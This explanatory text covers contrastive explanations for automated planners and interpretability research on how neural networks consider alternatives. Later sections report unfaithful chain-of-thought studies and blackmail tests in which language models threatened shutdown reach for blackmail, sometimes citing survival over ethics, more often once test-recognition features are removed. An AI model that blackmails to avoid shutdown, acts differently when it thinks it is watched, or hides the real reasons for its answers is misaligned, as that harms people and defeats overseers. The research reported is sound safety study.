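In the warehouse example, the robot Jerry carries both pallets, and a user might ask why the other robot, Tom, does not load the second one. The program adds a flag to the model that only this action can set and makes the flag part of the goal, so the planner must have Tom load the pallet. The new plan takes 23.502 units of time, compared with 20.003 for the original.

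A planner can meet such a constraint without making any real use of the action. When Krarup and colleagues required Tom to set up shelf 4, he did so, but the rest of the plan changed little. The plan took 23.004 units and would have worked just as well without the new shelf. They then added a stricter constraint, requiring the action to contribute to a goal. In the resulting plan of 29.003 units, Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and immediately picks it up again. This makes setting up the shelf formally necessary, but few users would have had this in mind. The user's suggestion appears to add about 3 units to the plan under the first constraint and 9 under the second.

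Fox and colleagues met the same problem with two planetary rovers. In the original plan, Rover 0 collects a rock sample and Rover 1 does everything else, which takes about 53 units of time. When they removed Rover 0's sampling action, the planner gave all the work to Rover 1, and the plan grew to about 63 units. To answer why Rover 1 now does everything, they required the plan to include at least one action by Rover 0. The planner drove Rover 0 to the rock but gave it nothing else to do.

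They then required Rover 0 to achieve one of the goals without taking the rock sample, and the planner returned no plan. They propose answering that the planner cannot find such a plan. That is accurate, but it leaves open whether no plan exists or the search missed one. They settled this by examining the model. Rover 0 cannot reach the soil that the mission needs, and only Rover 1 has a suitable camera for the picture, so the rock sample is the only task Rover 0 can do.

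Krarup and colleagues built their method into a program and tested it in a second, mainly qualitative user study. They expected that users would usually find the exchange helpful and end it with an agreed plan. They report that users who asked a variety of questions converged quickly on the plans they wanted, which supports the method as a way of reaching an acceptable plan. It is harder to establish whether users also come to understand the original choice. The researchers point out that the program has no access to the user's own model, so it cannot determine whether someone who stops asking questions has accepted the first plan, preferred a later one or rejected them all.

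### What the cost comparison proves

A new plan that costs less than the original is more conclusive evidence about the foil than one that costs more. Let p be the cost of the original plan, r the cost of the new one, and m the lowest cost of any plan that satisfies the foil. Since the new plan satisfies the foil, r is at least m.

If r is less than p, the original plan was not optimal. The constraint only removes plans from the model, so the new plan was available from the start. That one valid plan is enough to prove that the user was right.

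If r is greater than p, the comparison shows only that m is no higher than r. The best plan that satisfies the foil may still cost less than p. To prove that the foil is no better, one needs either a planner guaranteed to find the cheapest plan under the constraint or a lower bound on m that is at least p. (A later section deals with such proofs.)

For example, suppose the robot's planner returns the first route it completes, which is A at 10. The user asks why the plan includes A rather than leaving it out, the most common kind of question in the study. The program forbids A and runs the planner again. If the planner tries C first, it returns a route of 12, so avoiding A seems to add 2. If it tries B first, it returns a route of 9, which proves that A was not the best choice. The search order therefore determines whether the user hears that the plan was sound or that it was a mistake.

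One of the published warehouse plans seems to have a gap of this kind. A user asks why Tom sets up shelf 1 at 8.001 rather than at least eight minutes later. In the new plan he sets it up at 17.000, and Krarup and colleagues report that this delays the final delivery by 7.5 minutes because Tom blocks Jerry's way to the shelf. But the question only requires a delay until 16.001. By then Tom is waiting at the shelf and Jerry has loaded the pallet, so the remaining steps could apparently all happen about a minute earlier. In that case the user's suggestion would delay the final delivery by about 6.5 minutes, and the other minute would come from how the program or the planner handled the question.

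Constraints can also help a planner. Krarup and colleagues explain that a constraint may remove partial plans that looked promising but led nowhere, or change the order in which the planner tries its options. A planner can therefore find a better plan after a user has restricted it. If the planner repeatedly returns worse plans for a foil, that is some evidence against the foil, because each search could have found a better one. The evidence is weak if the same heuristic misleads the planner every time.

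### Explaining why the costs differ

A user who learns that the foil costs 3 more may still want to know why. One method is to remove a feature of the problem, such as a weight limit on a bridge, and to see whether the gap disappears. In 2026, Krarup, Coles and colleagues, in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, examined whether people explain such gaps in a similar way. They measure how much of the gap a feature accounts for by its degree of convergence:

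convergence = 1 − (gap without the feature) / (gap with the feature)

Suppose the robot takes route B, which needs 9, over route C, which needs 12, a gap of 3. If C's second leg needs 6 instead of 3 only because of a speed limit, removing the limit brings C down to 9. The gap falls to zero, so the convergence is 1. B stays at 9, so the speed limit explains the gap without altering the original plan. A feature that accounted for only half of the gap would score 0.5.

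The researchers gave 20 people four planning problems, showed them the optimal plan for each, and asked them to explain why certain constraints made the plan worse or the problem unsolvable. Of the 160 explanations, 123 gave a cause and 37 only described the difference. The explanations referred to features of the problem 265 times. In 159 of those cases, removing the feature closed the whole gap the constraint had created, and in 48 it left the gap unchanged. In a problem about a satellite, for example, several people blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, although the satellite could do this while doing other things.

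In this study, "cause" means a feature of the problem that makes one plan cost more than another, not whatever led the planner to choose. With optimal plans, the cost difference depends only on the problem, so some feature of the problem must explain it. With an incomplete planner, part of the difference may come from the search, as the extra minute in the warehouse may have. If it does, no feature of the problem will explain that part.

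### Explanations that name a search limit

Sometimes the most useful answer is that the planner would have found the alternative the user asked about if it had searched for longer or started somewhere else. In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues built programs that produce such answers. Motion planners, which work out how to move a robot's body from one position to another without hitting anything, often rely on random sampling or local optimisation.

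In one of their experiments, a simulated robot had to reach a shelf, and the planner had 10 seconds to find a path. The researchers posed as a user who had expected the robot to pass to the left of a table. Their program reran the planner with a much longer limit and stopped it when its current path came close enough to the expected one, which took about 30 seconds. The program then reported that the planner had returned its original path because of a low time budget, and that "it would find B [the expected path] if the time budget was 30s".

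This answer gives a cause in the search that a developer can act on. A planner of this type keeps looking for better paths and normally switches only when it finds one, so if it eventually settles near B, B was probably better than its earlier path. If B is worse than the path the planner already has, a longer search is unlikely to settle there, and the method can't provide an explanation. The 30-second figure is also less exact than it sounds, because it comes from a single run of a planner that samples at random.

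The starting path can matter in the same way. In another experiment, a robot arm had to move from above a table to below it. The planner, a local optimiser called Trajopt, began with a straight path between the two positions and failed to find a way round the table. The program then tried random starting paths until one led to a solution, and gave the original starting path as the reason for the failure. If every attempt had failed, it would have reported an "unfeasible or hard problem", which leaves open whether a solution exists.

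Brandão and colleagues also answered questions about paths from Trajopt, but their program seems to present a justification as a cause. A user asks why the robot does not approach a handle from the front. The suggested path hits an object, so the program finds the nearest path that does not and compares its cost with that of the original. The original has a lower cost, and the program gives this as the reason for the choice. But Trajopt improves a single starting path and does not compare the result with other approaches, so the starting path probably determined the result whichever path had the lower cost. The program mentions the starting path only when the alternative has a lower cost, in which case it replies that Trajopt needed a starting path closer to that alternative.

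The researchers asked 29 roboticists, with a median of four years' experience in motion planning, to rate four explanations from 1 to 7. The median rating was 6 for each. The roboticists also rated how well the planners they already used explain failure, and the median was 4. These scores are only loosely comparable, because two of the four new explanations concerned failure while the other two answered contrastive questions.

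Three of the roboticists asked why the path to the left of the table took longer to find, for instance whether it led through a narrow passage. Three others thought that the planner should have tried several starting points by default, so for them an explanation that named the search limit also described a fault to fix.

### Explanations from the search tree

A program that keeps the planner's search tree can describe what the search did, but the tree may hold very little about the foil. Baier and Kaisers give the example of a chess student who asks why a program recommends such a timid move. The student could capture the enemy queen, but this would lead to such an obviously bad exchange that the program spent no time on it, so the best explanation lies in moves that the search never explored.

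They suggest running an alternative search, such as one that favours capturing the queen, and comparing its results with those of the original. This will often show the student what goes wrong after the capture. It may also show that the capture is a good move after all, in which case the program should change its recommendation. Baier and Kaisers add that even if the student turns out to be right, ignoring the capture may have been the best use of limited time, given the information the program had at the time.

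In *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025) generate explanations from statistics that the search already collects. Some versions of Monte Carlo tree search record when a line of play is a proven win or loss, so the program can distinguish a proven result from an estimate. In one position from the board game Breakthrough, the program reports that the chosen move leads to a proven win in two turns.

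The program also reports when the chosen move did not have the best estimated chance of winning. In a game of Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe, the chosen move had an estimated chance of 54.04% and another move was 0.02% better. The program explains that the other move had fewer visits and that this influenced the result. Comparing only the winning chances would have given the user the wrong reason.

An example from Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row, is less reassuring. There were 221 possible moves, and the search ran 4,671 simulations. The chosen move had an estimated winning chance of 54.91%, but the program lists 95 moves with higher estimates, including one that was 45.09 percentage points higher. That move's estimate was therefore 100%, meaning it had won every simulation in which the search tried it.

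There were probably very few of these. The chosen move received 1,111 simulations, which left an average of about 16 for each of the others. The program nevertheless describes 89 moves as highly likely wins. It says that the best of the rejected moves lost out because of another statistic, which averages the results of simulations in which a move occurs at any later point. It does not give the number of times the search tried that move, so the user cannot tell whether 100% is strong evidence or the result of a few lucky games. (The system is a proof of concept, and Kowalski and colleagues did not test it on users.)

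*Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extends the planner's search when the saved tree has too little evidence to answer a user's question. A language model first turns the question into a structured form that includes the state, action and path in question. The system then uses rules written by the researchers to check whether the tree contains enough information about them. If it doesn't, the planner runs more simulations from the relevant point in the tree, which takes less time than starting again. Finally, the language model writes an answer from the visit counts, values and risks.

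The researchers tested the system on FrozenLake, a small grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. The ice is slippery and sometimes sends the agent in the wrong direction. They wrote 21 questions, each with a saved tree.

| Part of the system | Correct |
|---|---|
| Identifying the type of question | 18 of 21 |
| Identifying the state | 20 of 21 |
| Identifying the action | 15 of 21 |
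| Identifying the path | 19 of 21 |
| Deciding whether the tree could answer the question | 21 of 21 |
| Mentioning all the required evidence in the answer | 15 of 21 |

Handwritten rules achieved the perfect score for deciding whether a question could be answered from the tree, but the test set was small. The weakest result, for identifying the action, matters most for questions about a foil, because the system uses the action to decide which branch to expand. If it misreads the question, it may collect evidence about the wrong alternative. Lu and colleagues did not evaluate the expansion step separately.

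Lu and colleagues also discuss a sample answer about why the agent moved left. The answer compares left with down and right but omits up. They say the user can't tell whether the agent was unable to move up, the search explored that move too little, or the answer just left it out. This is their own judgement of one example, since they had no test users, but a contrastive answer should distinguish these possibilities.

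The sample has another fault, which they do not mention. It gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in the next. The risk of moving left was 58.4%, so by the first figure down was safer and by the second it was more dangerous. A check that the answer mentions risk would not catch this. (Whether a language model gives true reasons for its own choices is a separate problem, for the next section.)

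Expanding the tree later also produces new statistics, which people can use to justify or criticise the choice but which did not influence it. An accurate answer would keep them separate from the original ones: "The planner had simulated this action four times when it chose. We have since simulated it a thousand times, and it does look worse." Even the later estimate may be wrong if the search has a systematic weakness. In the chess experiments described earlier, UCT still misjudged some traps after researchers started the search inside them.

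### Effects on trust

A contrastive answer can be much shorter than a full one because it leaves out what A and B have in common. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) measures the difference for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which choose among plans written in advance, each with conditions for its use. In one example, an agent uses its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation of why it fetched the card has six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out of her office. Explaining why it did not borrow someone else's card takes only two: it had its own card and preferred to use it.

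Such an agent has its options and preferences written down, and it explains a choice using the same conditions that determined it. The justification it gives therefore largely matches the actual cause, which makes its answers easier to get right than a search planner's.

Winikoff tested the explanations on people, using an imaginary pancake-making robot and an imaginary search-and-rescue drone. He analysed 104 responses after removing careless and inconsistent ones. On a five-point scale, people given contrastive explanations had a median trust of 3.5 in the robot and 3.67 in the drone, compared with 3.0 and 3.17 for people given full explanations. Participants preferred the contrastive version in two of the six scenarios and the full version in two others, with no significant difference in the rest.

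Explanations did not significantly increase trust. In two scenarios, people who received a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received none. Winikoff suspects the full explanations were too long or complicated.

The choice of foil may also explain some of the mixed results. In one scenario, the contrastive answer explained why the robot turned a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. The answer therefore left out that the pancake was ready to turn, which was perhaps what participants wanted to know. Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil themselves.

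This experiment cannot show whether people would have noticed a false explanation, because all its explanations came from the agent's actual rules. A cost comparison made after the fact is also short and contrastive, and users might trust it just as much if they have no record of the search to check it against.

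## Finding the alternatives inside a neural network planner

The explanations so far depend on a planner that keeps a record of its search, or on a model that someone can constrain and hand back to the planner. A neural network often provides neither. A language model writes a travel plan one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a game-playing network takes in the board and puts out a move. AlphaGo's policy network at least fed its priors into a tree search that counted visits. A network that works alone may compare several options on the way to its output, but it leaves no tree, frontier or visit counts to inspect. (A language model is a network trained to predict text, and not a model in the sense of a description of states and actions.)

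Whether such a network considered route B depends on how we define "considered." Researchers look for evidence in three places.

| Where they look | What would count for route B | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning text | The network writes about B before it answers | It may write about B without any effect on the choice, or weigh B without writing about it |
| The activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output | Researchers can read B off these numbers | The network may not use the information, or may hold it in a form that nobody can read |
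| Repeated samples | The network chooses B in some reruns | It may never have weighed B in the original run |

A network's written output, activations and reruns can give different evidence about the alternatives to a single choice. For example, a network might write nothing about route B, but represent it in its activations and choose it in three reruns out of a hundred.

### What the reasoning text leaves out

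Many language models write a chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects the factors that determined the answer. Nobody knows all of those factors, so researchers usually plant one and check whether the text mentions it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the answer. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a rate under 20% for the same study. The lower figure may cover only particular kinds of hint, rather than being an average over all of them.

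Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight language models and 498 questions. Each network answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the network switched to the hinted answer. Five of the hints were written statements, and these produced 10,276 switches. The sixth only changed the order of the options, so the reasoning text had no statement to mention. Young then judged the reasoning text in two ways. The first used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second relied mainly on matching words, with a panel of three language models for doubtful cases.

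| Hint | Switches | Acknowledged, by Sonnet 4's judgement | Acknowledged, mainly by word matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
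| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The row for the professor has the largest gap. Word matching accepts any text that mentions the professor's opinion, while Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the answer was based on it. Many of the texts probably mention the professor but give other reasons for the answer. Questions about a foil raise the same ambiguity, because a sentence about route B does not show that the network considered B when choosing a route.

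The rates also differ greatly between networks, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, as judged by Sonnet 4. For DeepSeek-R1, Young reports 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the network may have changed between the two studies, and that the new criterion was broader. A single faithfulness rate for language models in general is of little use because the rate depends so much on the test.

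Some of the apparent unfaithfulness may also come from the experiment's design. Young compared a single hinted run with a single unhinted one. A network with low confidence in its answer may switch to the hinted option for reasons unrelated to the hint. Its text would then be right not to mention the hint, but the experiment would count it as unfaithful.

A user who sees only the final answer learns much less. By a rougher keyword count, the hint was mentioned in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in the answer in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young takes this as a sign that networks suppress the acknowledgement. But the answers may omit the hint simply because an answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short.

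Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports similar failures on ordinary questions. In some cases the network was systematically biased towards certain answers and wrote a justification that left the bias out. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), however, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might lead the network to recall a fact that supports the suggested answer. Reasoning that cites only this fact would be incomplete, but the fact could still have influenced the choice.

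The text can also describe a process that never took place. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in 2024, to add 36 and 59. It gave the right answer, 95. When they asked how, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Its activations told a different story. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92, another worked out that it had to end in 5, and the network combined the two. It had learned to describe addition from texts written by people, and had learned to add separately. (This was an explanation after the answer, which may be less reliable than reasoning before it.)

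One way to test whether a network's written reasoning affects its answer is to insert errors into the reasoning, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* does, and check whether they change what the network writes next. If the network still reaches the same answer, that answer did not depend on the altered step. This only tests steps that are in the text, so it gives no information about options the network never wrote down.

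### Probing and intervention in Sokoban

Researchers look for unwritten options in the network's activations. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from those activations. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain information about that fact. The network may not use that information, so researchers next intervene by altering the activations and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

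In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found evidence of lookahead in the neural network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero, but they did not investigate a wider ability to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) investigated that ability in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The network had learned to play by trial and error, without an explicit model of the game or a search procedure.

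For each square of the eight-by-eight board, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either could also predict "never". Both far outperformed probes given only the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, which Bush and colleagues treat as the network's plan.

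The network runs three rounds of computation before each move, so the researchers could watch the plan change. In one puzzle, the plan first sent a box along a short route that was not feasible, then replaced it with a longer one. The first route comes close to being an alternative that a planner has examined and found worse. But the probe does not show why that route disappeared, and the evidence for such revisions consists of examples the researchers selected.

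They then built 200 puzzles with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Without intervention, the network took the short route. To make it take the long route, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the required direction to those at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random patterns of similar strength.

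| Layer of the network | Player, probe patterns | Player, random patterns | Box, probe patterns | Box, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The represented plan therefore influences the moves. Random patterns worked surprisingly often, but their success varied widely between sets, and the probe patterns worked better at every layer.

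The result is limited evidence for answering a question about a foil. The network follows the long route once researchers have written that route into its activations, but it may not have considered the route beforehand. The probes may also miss a rejected route if the network stores it in a different form from the plan it carries out, because they were trained on what the network eventually did.

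### Planned words in poems

Researchers have found an unchosen alternative in a language model's activations without putting it there. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". To find out how the network arrived at this word, they trained a more readable stand-in for parts of it, made up of units called features that often correspond to a single concept. They then traced which features had contributed to "rabbit".

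Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before the network had written any of the second line. "Habit" never appeared in the output, so a reader of the poem would not know it had been a candidate. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the network wrote towards "habit" instead, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed as well. This kind of intervention had an effect only at the line break.

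Researchers injected the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 other poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. One line listed as a success ends with "hare", so the count may include near misses. As in Sokoban, these injections show that a planned word can steer the output, but not that the network would otherwise have considered "rabbit" in a poem about falling rain.

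The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the network sometimes doesn't plan ahead or their tool missed some of the planned words. Their method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of all the prompts they tried. Even in the couplet about the carrot, the two candidates are clearer than the reason the network chose "rabbit".

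Probing alone cannot show whether a network uses the information a probe finds. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, studied rhyming couplets in three families of language models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. In all three, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then tested whether the networks relied on this information by using activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. Gemma-3-27B did, but the other models apparently did not use the information at the line break.

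By contrast, *What's the plan?* reports that steering the activations changes the rhyme, or the answer to a question, in many language models. The two findings may be compatible, because a strong artificial signal can push a network towards a word even if the network does not normally rely on a signal at that point.

### Options that a network does not voice

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a more general tool for reading such unspoken words. For every token in the vocabulary, the tool finds the pattern of activations that, on average over a thousand prompts, makes the network more likely to produce that token now or later. Researchers can then list the words whose patterns are strongest at any point. They can also swap one word's pattern for another's without changing the other activations.

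Most of the researchers' experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the network had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "night". When the network began the second line, the tool showed "fight", and the line ended with "the coming fight". After the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended with "morning light". The network had changed the word before the rhyme to suit the new ending.

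Another experiment involved a choice between A and B. The prompt listed past choices ending in A, described the last outcome as having made the network happy or sad, and included an instruction to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. After a happy outcome, the tool showed words such as "repeat", and the network chose A. After a sad one, it showed "switch", and the network chose B. Swapping these patterns reversed the choice in both directions. The prompt had named both strategies, but only the one the network followed was strongly present. The network may have ruled out the other before the tool could detect it, or may not have evaluated it at all.

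The clearest evidence that a network represented an option it did not take comes from a test that tempts it to commit blackmail. In the test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant with access to a company's email and reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the tool showed "leverage", "threatening" and the first part of "blackmail". Yet the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs.

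The tool also showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the network had recognised the test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the patterns for about thirty such words, the network attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Blackmail was therefore an action the network could choose, and recognising the test had helped keep it from doing so. The word list alone would have been weaker evidence, because a careful reader of those emails would also think of blackmail without intending to commit it.

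A list of words does not show how the concepts relate to each other, and the tool covers only concepts whose name is a single token. Some computation also bypasses these patterns. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the network was processing a Spanish passage, the network named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A network could in principle also reject an alternative through computation that bypasses these patterns, and the tool would not detect it.

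### Resampling the reasoning

Researchers can resample a language model's output without access to its activations. They keep the text up to a certain point, delete the rest and have the model continue from there many times. The model normally picks each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same text can lead to different reasoning and a different choice.

Suppose a language model plans the robot's trip and chooses route B. If we restart it 100 times from just before its fourth sentence, it chooses B 55 times, A 40 times and C 5 times. If we restart it 100 times from just after that sentence, it chooses B 98 times. The fourth sentence largely settled the choice, and until then A had been a serious possibility. *Thought Anchors* (2025) uses this approach to measure how much each sentence affects the final answer and the sentences that follow. The approach can distinguish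 a sentence that sets a new course from one that carries out a step the earlier text had already determined.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to a version of the blackmail test. From each of four open-weight language models, they took 20 runs that had ended in blackmail and resampled 100 times from every sentence. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six types, including explicit blackmail, whistleblowing, professional appeals and acceptance of the shutdown.

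Deleting a sentence often fails to remove its idea, because the network writes something similar a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore counted how many times they had to intervene before an idea stayed away. They then measured a sentence's importance using only the runs in which nothing like it came back:

importance of S = D_KL(outcomes when nothing like S appears ‖ outcomes when S is present)

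D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Some sentences gave self-preservation as a reason, such as a statement that the assistant's survival came before ethics. These were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four interventions, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If blackmail and no blackmail were the only outcomes and equally likely, importance of this size would mean a shift of about two to four percentage points in the probability of blackmail. Sentences that formed the plan, such as a proposal to email the executive and threaten to expose the affair, mattered more. Removing the statement about survival made almost no difference to the outcome, although a reader could easily take it as the reason for the blackmail.

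Macar and colleagues do not claim to have settled whether self-preservation influenced the networks, since resampling shows only what happens when the text changes. A concern could remain in the activations even if the network doesn't write it down. In the other blackmail test, Gurnee and colleagues found "survival" and "preservation" in Sonnet 4.5's activations as it read about the shutdown, but that was a different network, so the two results cannot simply be combined.

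Resampling also casts some doubt on experiments that insert sentences by hand. Macar and colleagues tried to deter blackmail by adding sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other runs had little effect. Sentences with the same meaning had much larger effects when the network itself had produced them at that point, and in some cases they eliminated blackmail. A network may ignore or correct text that it would not have written, so a test that damages the reasoning with such text can make the reasoning look less important than it is.

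Sometimes no single sentence settles the choice. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues took 40 questions on which a hint giving a professor's supposed opinion had made a network more likely to give a wrong answer. For each question, they chose a piece of reasoning that reached that answer without mentioning the professor. They copied its first sentence into a prompt without the hint and let the network continue 100 times, then repeated this with the first two sentences, and so on. The share of runs that ended in the wrong answer usually rose gradually as they added sentences. The hint had apparently influenced many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back and check. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the network had seen the hint.

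Resampling 100 times from each sentence in a 50-sentence chain takes 5,000 runs, and Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring. It also has a limit that more computing power would not remove. If a rerun leads to route A, then A was a likely choice from that point on, but the network may not have considered A in the run that led to B.

### When nothing turns up

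Failing to find an option is weak evidence that the network never considered it. For resampling, one can put a number on this. An option that the network chooses once in 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of staying out of a sample of 100. If 100 independent runs do not produce it, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 3%. (Estimating the probability of much rarer outputs takes other methods, which a later section covers.)

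The 180 runs of Sonnet 4.5 without blackmail suggest a rate below about 1.7% on those prompts. More runs would lower that limit, but they could not reveal an option that the network evaluates and rejects every time. Someone with only these runs might well have concluded that blackmail played no part in the network's processing, even though the activations contained words for it and changing those activations produced blackmail.

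A search of the activations can fail just as easily. A probe tests for one fact in one form, usually in one part of the network, and the network may hold the same information elsewhere or in a form that a simple classifier cannot detect. The reasoning text is no more reliable, since in 30% of Young's cases it did not mention a hint that had probably changed the answer.

Suppose a user asks why a language model did not send a robot along route B, and B appears neither in the reasoning text nor in 100 reruns. An accurate answer would be, "The model was unlikely to choose B from this prompt. We do not know whether it evaluated B and rejected it or never evaluated it."

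## What a choice reveals about goals when the search was incomplete

When people can't see how a planner searched, they often infer its goals from its choices. If the robot takes route A when route B was available, they tend to conclude that it prefers A. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference and use it to work out what people want from what they buy. The inference is sound only if the chooser considered the other option and judged it correctly, and an incomplete search may miss that option or misjudge it.

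### From a choice to a preference

Suppose the robot takes route A, which costs 10, although route B costs 9. It may dislike B for a reason that the costs don't include, or it may care only about cost and have missed B in its search. We start by giving each explanation a probability of 50% and assume that a robot takes A whenever it dislikes B or misses it.

If the search never misses B, a robot that only minimises cost never takes A, so the robot must dislike B. If the search misses B 40% of the time, the calculation changes:

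| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of taking A | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It dislikes B | 50% | 100% | 0.5 | 71% |
| It only minimises cost | 50% | 40% | 0.2 | 29% |

If the search misses B with probability m, the probability that the planner dislikes B is 1/(1 + m). If the search always misses B, this is 50%, the same as before we saw the choice.

If each miss is independent, ten trips along A raise the probability that the robot dislikes B above 99.9%. But a planner with a bad estimate for B may miss it every time. The 40% then describes our uncertainty about whether this planner has that fault, and ten trips are no more informative than one. Changing the search is more informative, for example by raising its budget until it evaluates B. A robot that only minimises cost will then switch to B, while one that dislikes B will stay with A.

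Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour, commonly treats mistakes as random noise. In the usual version, the chance of choosing an option rises exponentially with its value. If the chance is proportional to e^(−cost), a cost-minimising robot takes A about 26% of the time.

This kind of noise makes large mistakes very rare. If B cost 2 instead of 9, the same formula would give the robot a 0.03% chance of taking A, and an observer who saw this would be almost certain that the robot disliked B. But a search can overlook B because of a bad estimate, whatever B's true cost. With a miss rate of 40%, the observer should still be 71% sure that the robot disliked B.

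### Observers that allow for limited planning

In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) built an observer that models the agent as searching only a little way ahead. In this model, the agent runs a version of A* with a random limit on how many states it expands. It chooses each state to expand with probability proportional to e^(−f/γ), where f is the estimated total cost and γ sets the amount of randomness. When the search stops, the agent carries out the partial plan it has found, then plans again.

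The observer keeps many guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. As the agent moves, the observer gives more weight to the guesses that fit those moves and extends their plans when they run out. This way, the observer doesn't have to solve the whole problem for every possible goal in advance.

In one test, an agent in a maze wants a blue gem behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. The agent uses its first key to get closer to the gem without first collecting two other keys it needs, and can no longer reach the gem. The observer still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because a short search could easily lead to this mistake.

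Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their observer with one that assumes random noise in the agent's actions. They also gave one version of the noisy-action observer an unfair advantage by providing the observed paths in advance to help with its calculations. The table gives the share of cases in which each observer ranked the true goal first, three-quarters of the way through the agent's path.

| Task | Possible goals | Limited planning | Noisy actions | Noisy actions, with paths in advance |
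|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Detecting computer attacks | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The ordinary noisy-action observer did badly on the larger problems mainly because its calculations didn't converge. When it was given the paths in advance, it beat the new observer on all four tasks by this measure. These figures therefore support the new method mostly as a way of saving computation.

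A comparison with human judgement provides better evidence for the assumption about planning. Eight people guessed the agent's goal at intervals along ten paths, six of which were inefficient or ended in failure. Their average guesses correlated at 0.89 with those of the limited-planning observer and at 0.51 with those of the noisy-action observer that had the paths in advance. On one path, the agent turned back to fetch a key it had passed. The noisy-action observer still favoured the wrong gem, because it treated turning back as a plausible random slip.

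An observer can also be wrong about how the agent searches. In the blocks task, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their observer on a planner with a cruder heuristic than it assumed, and the observer's accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. They attribute part of the drop to the planner's more random behaviour. On paths from five human volunteers, whose planning method was unknown, the observer reached 79% in the maze and 73% with the blocks. In every test the observer chose from a short list of possible goals, such as three gems, so it could not infer other preferences, such as a dislike of a particular corridor.

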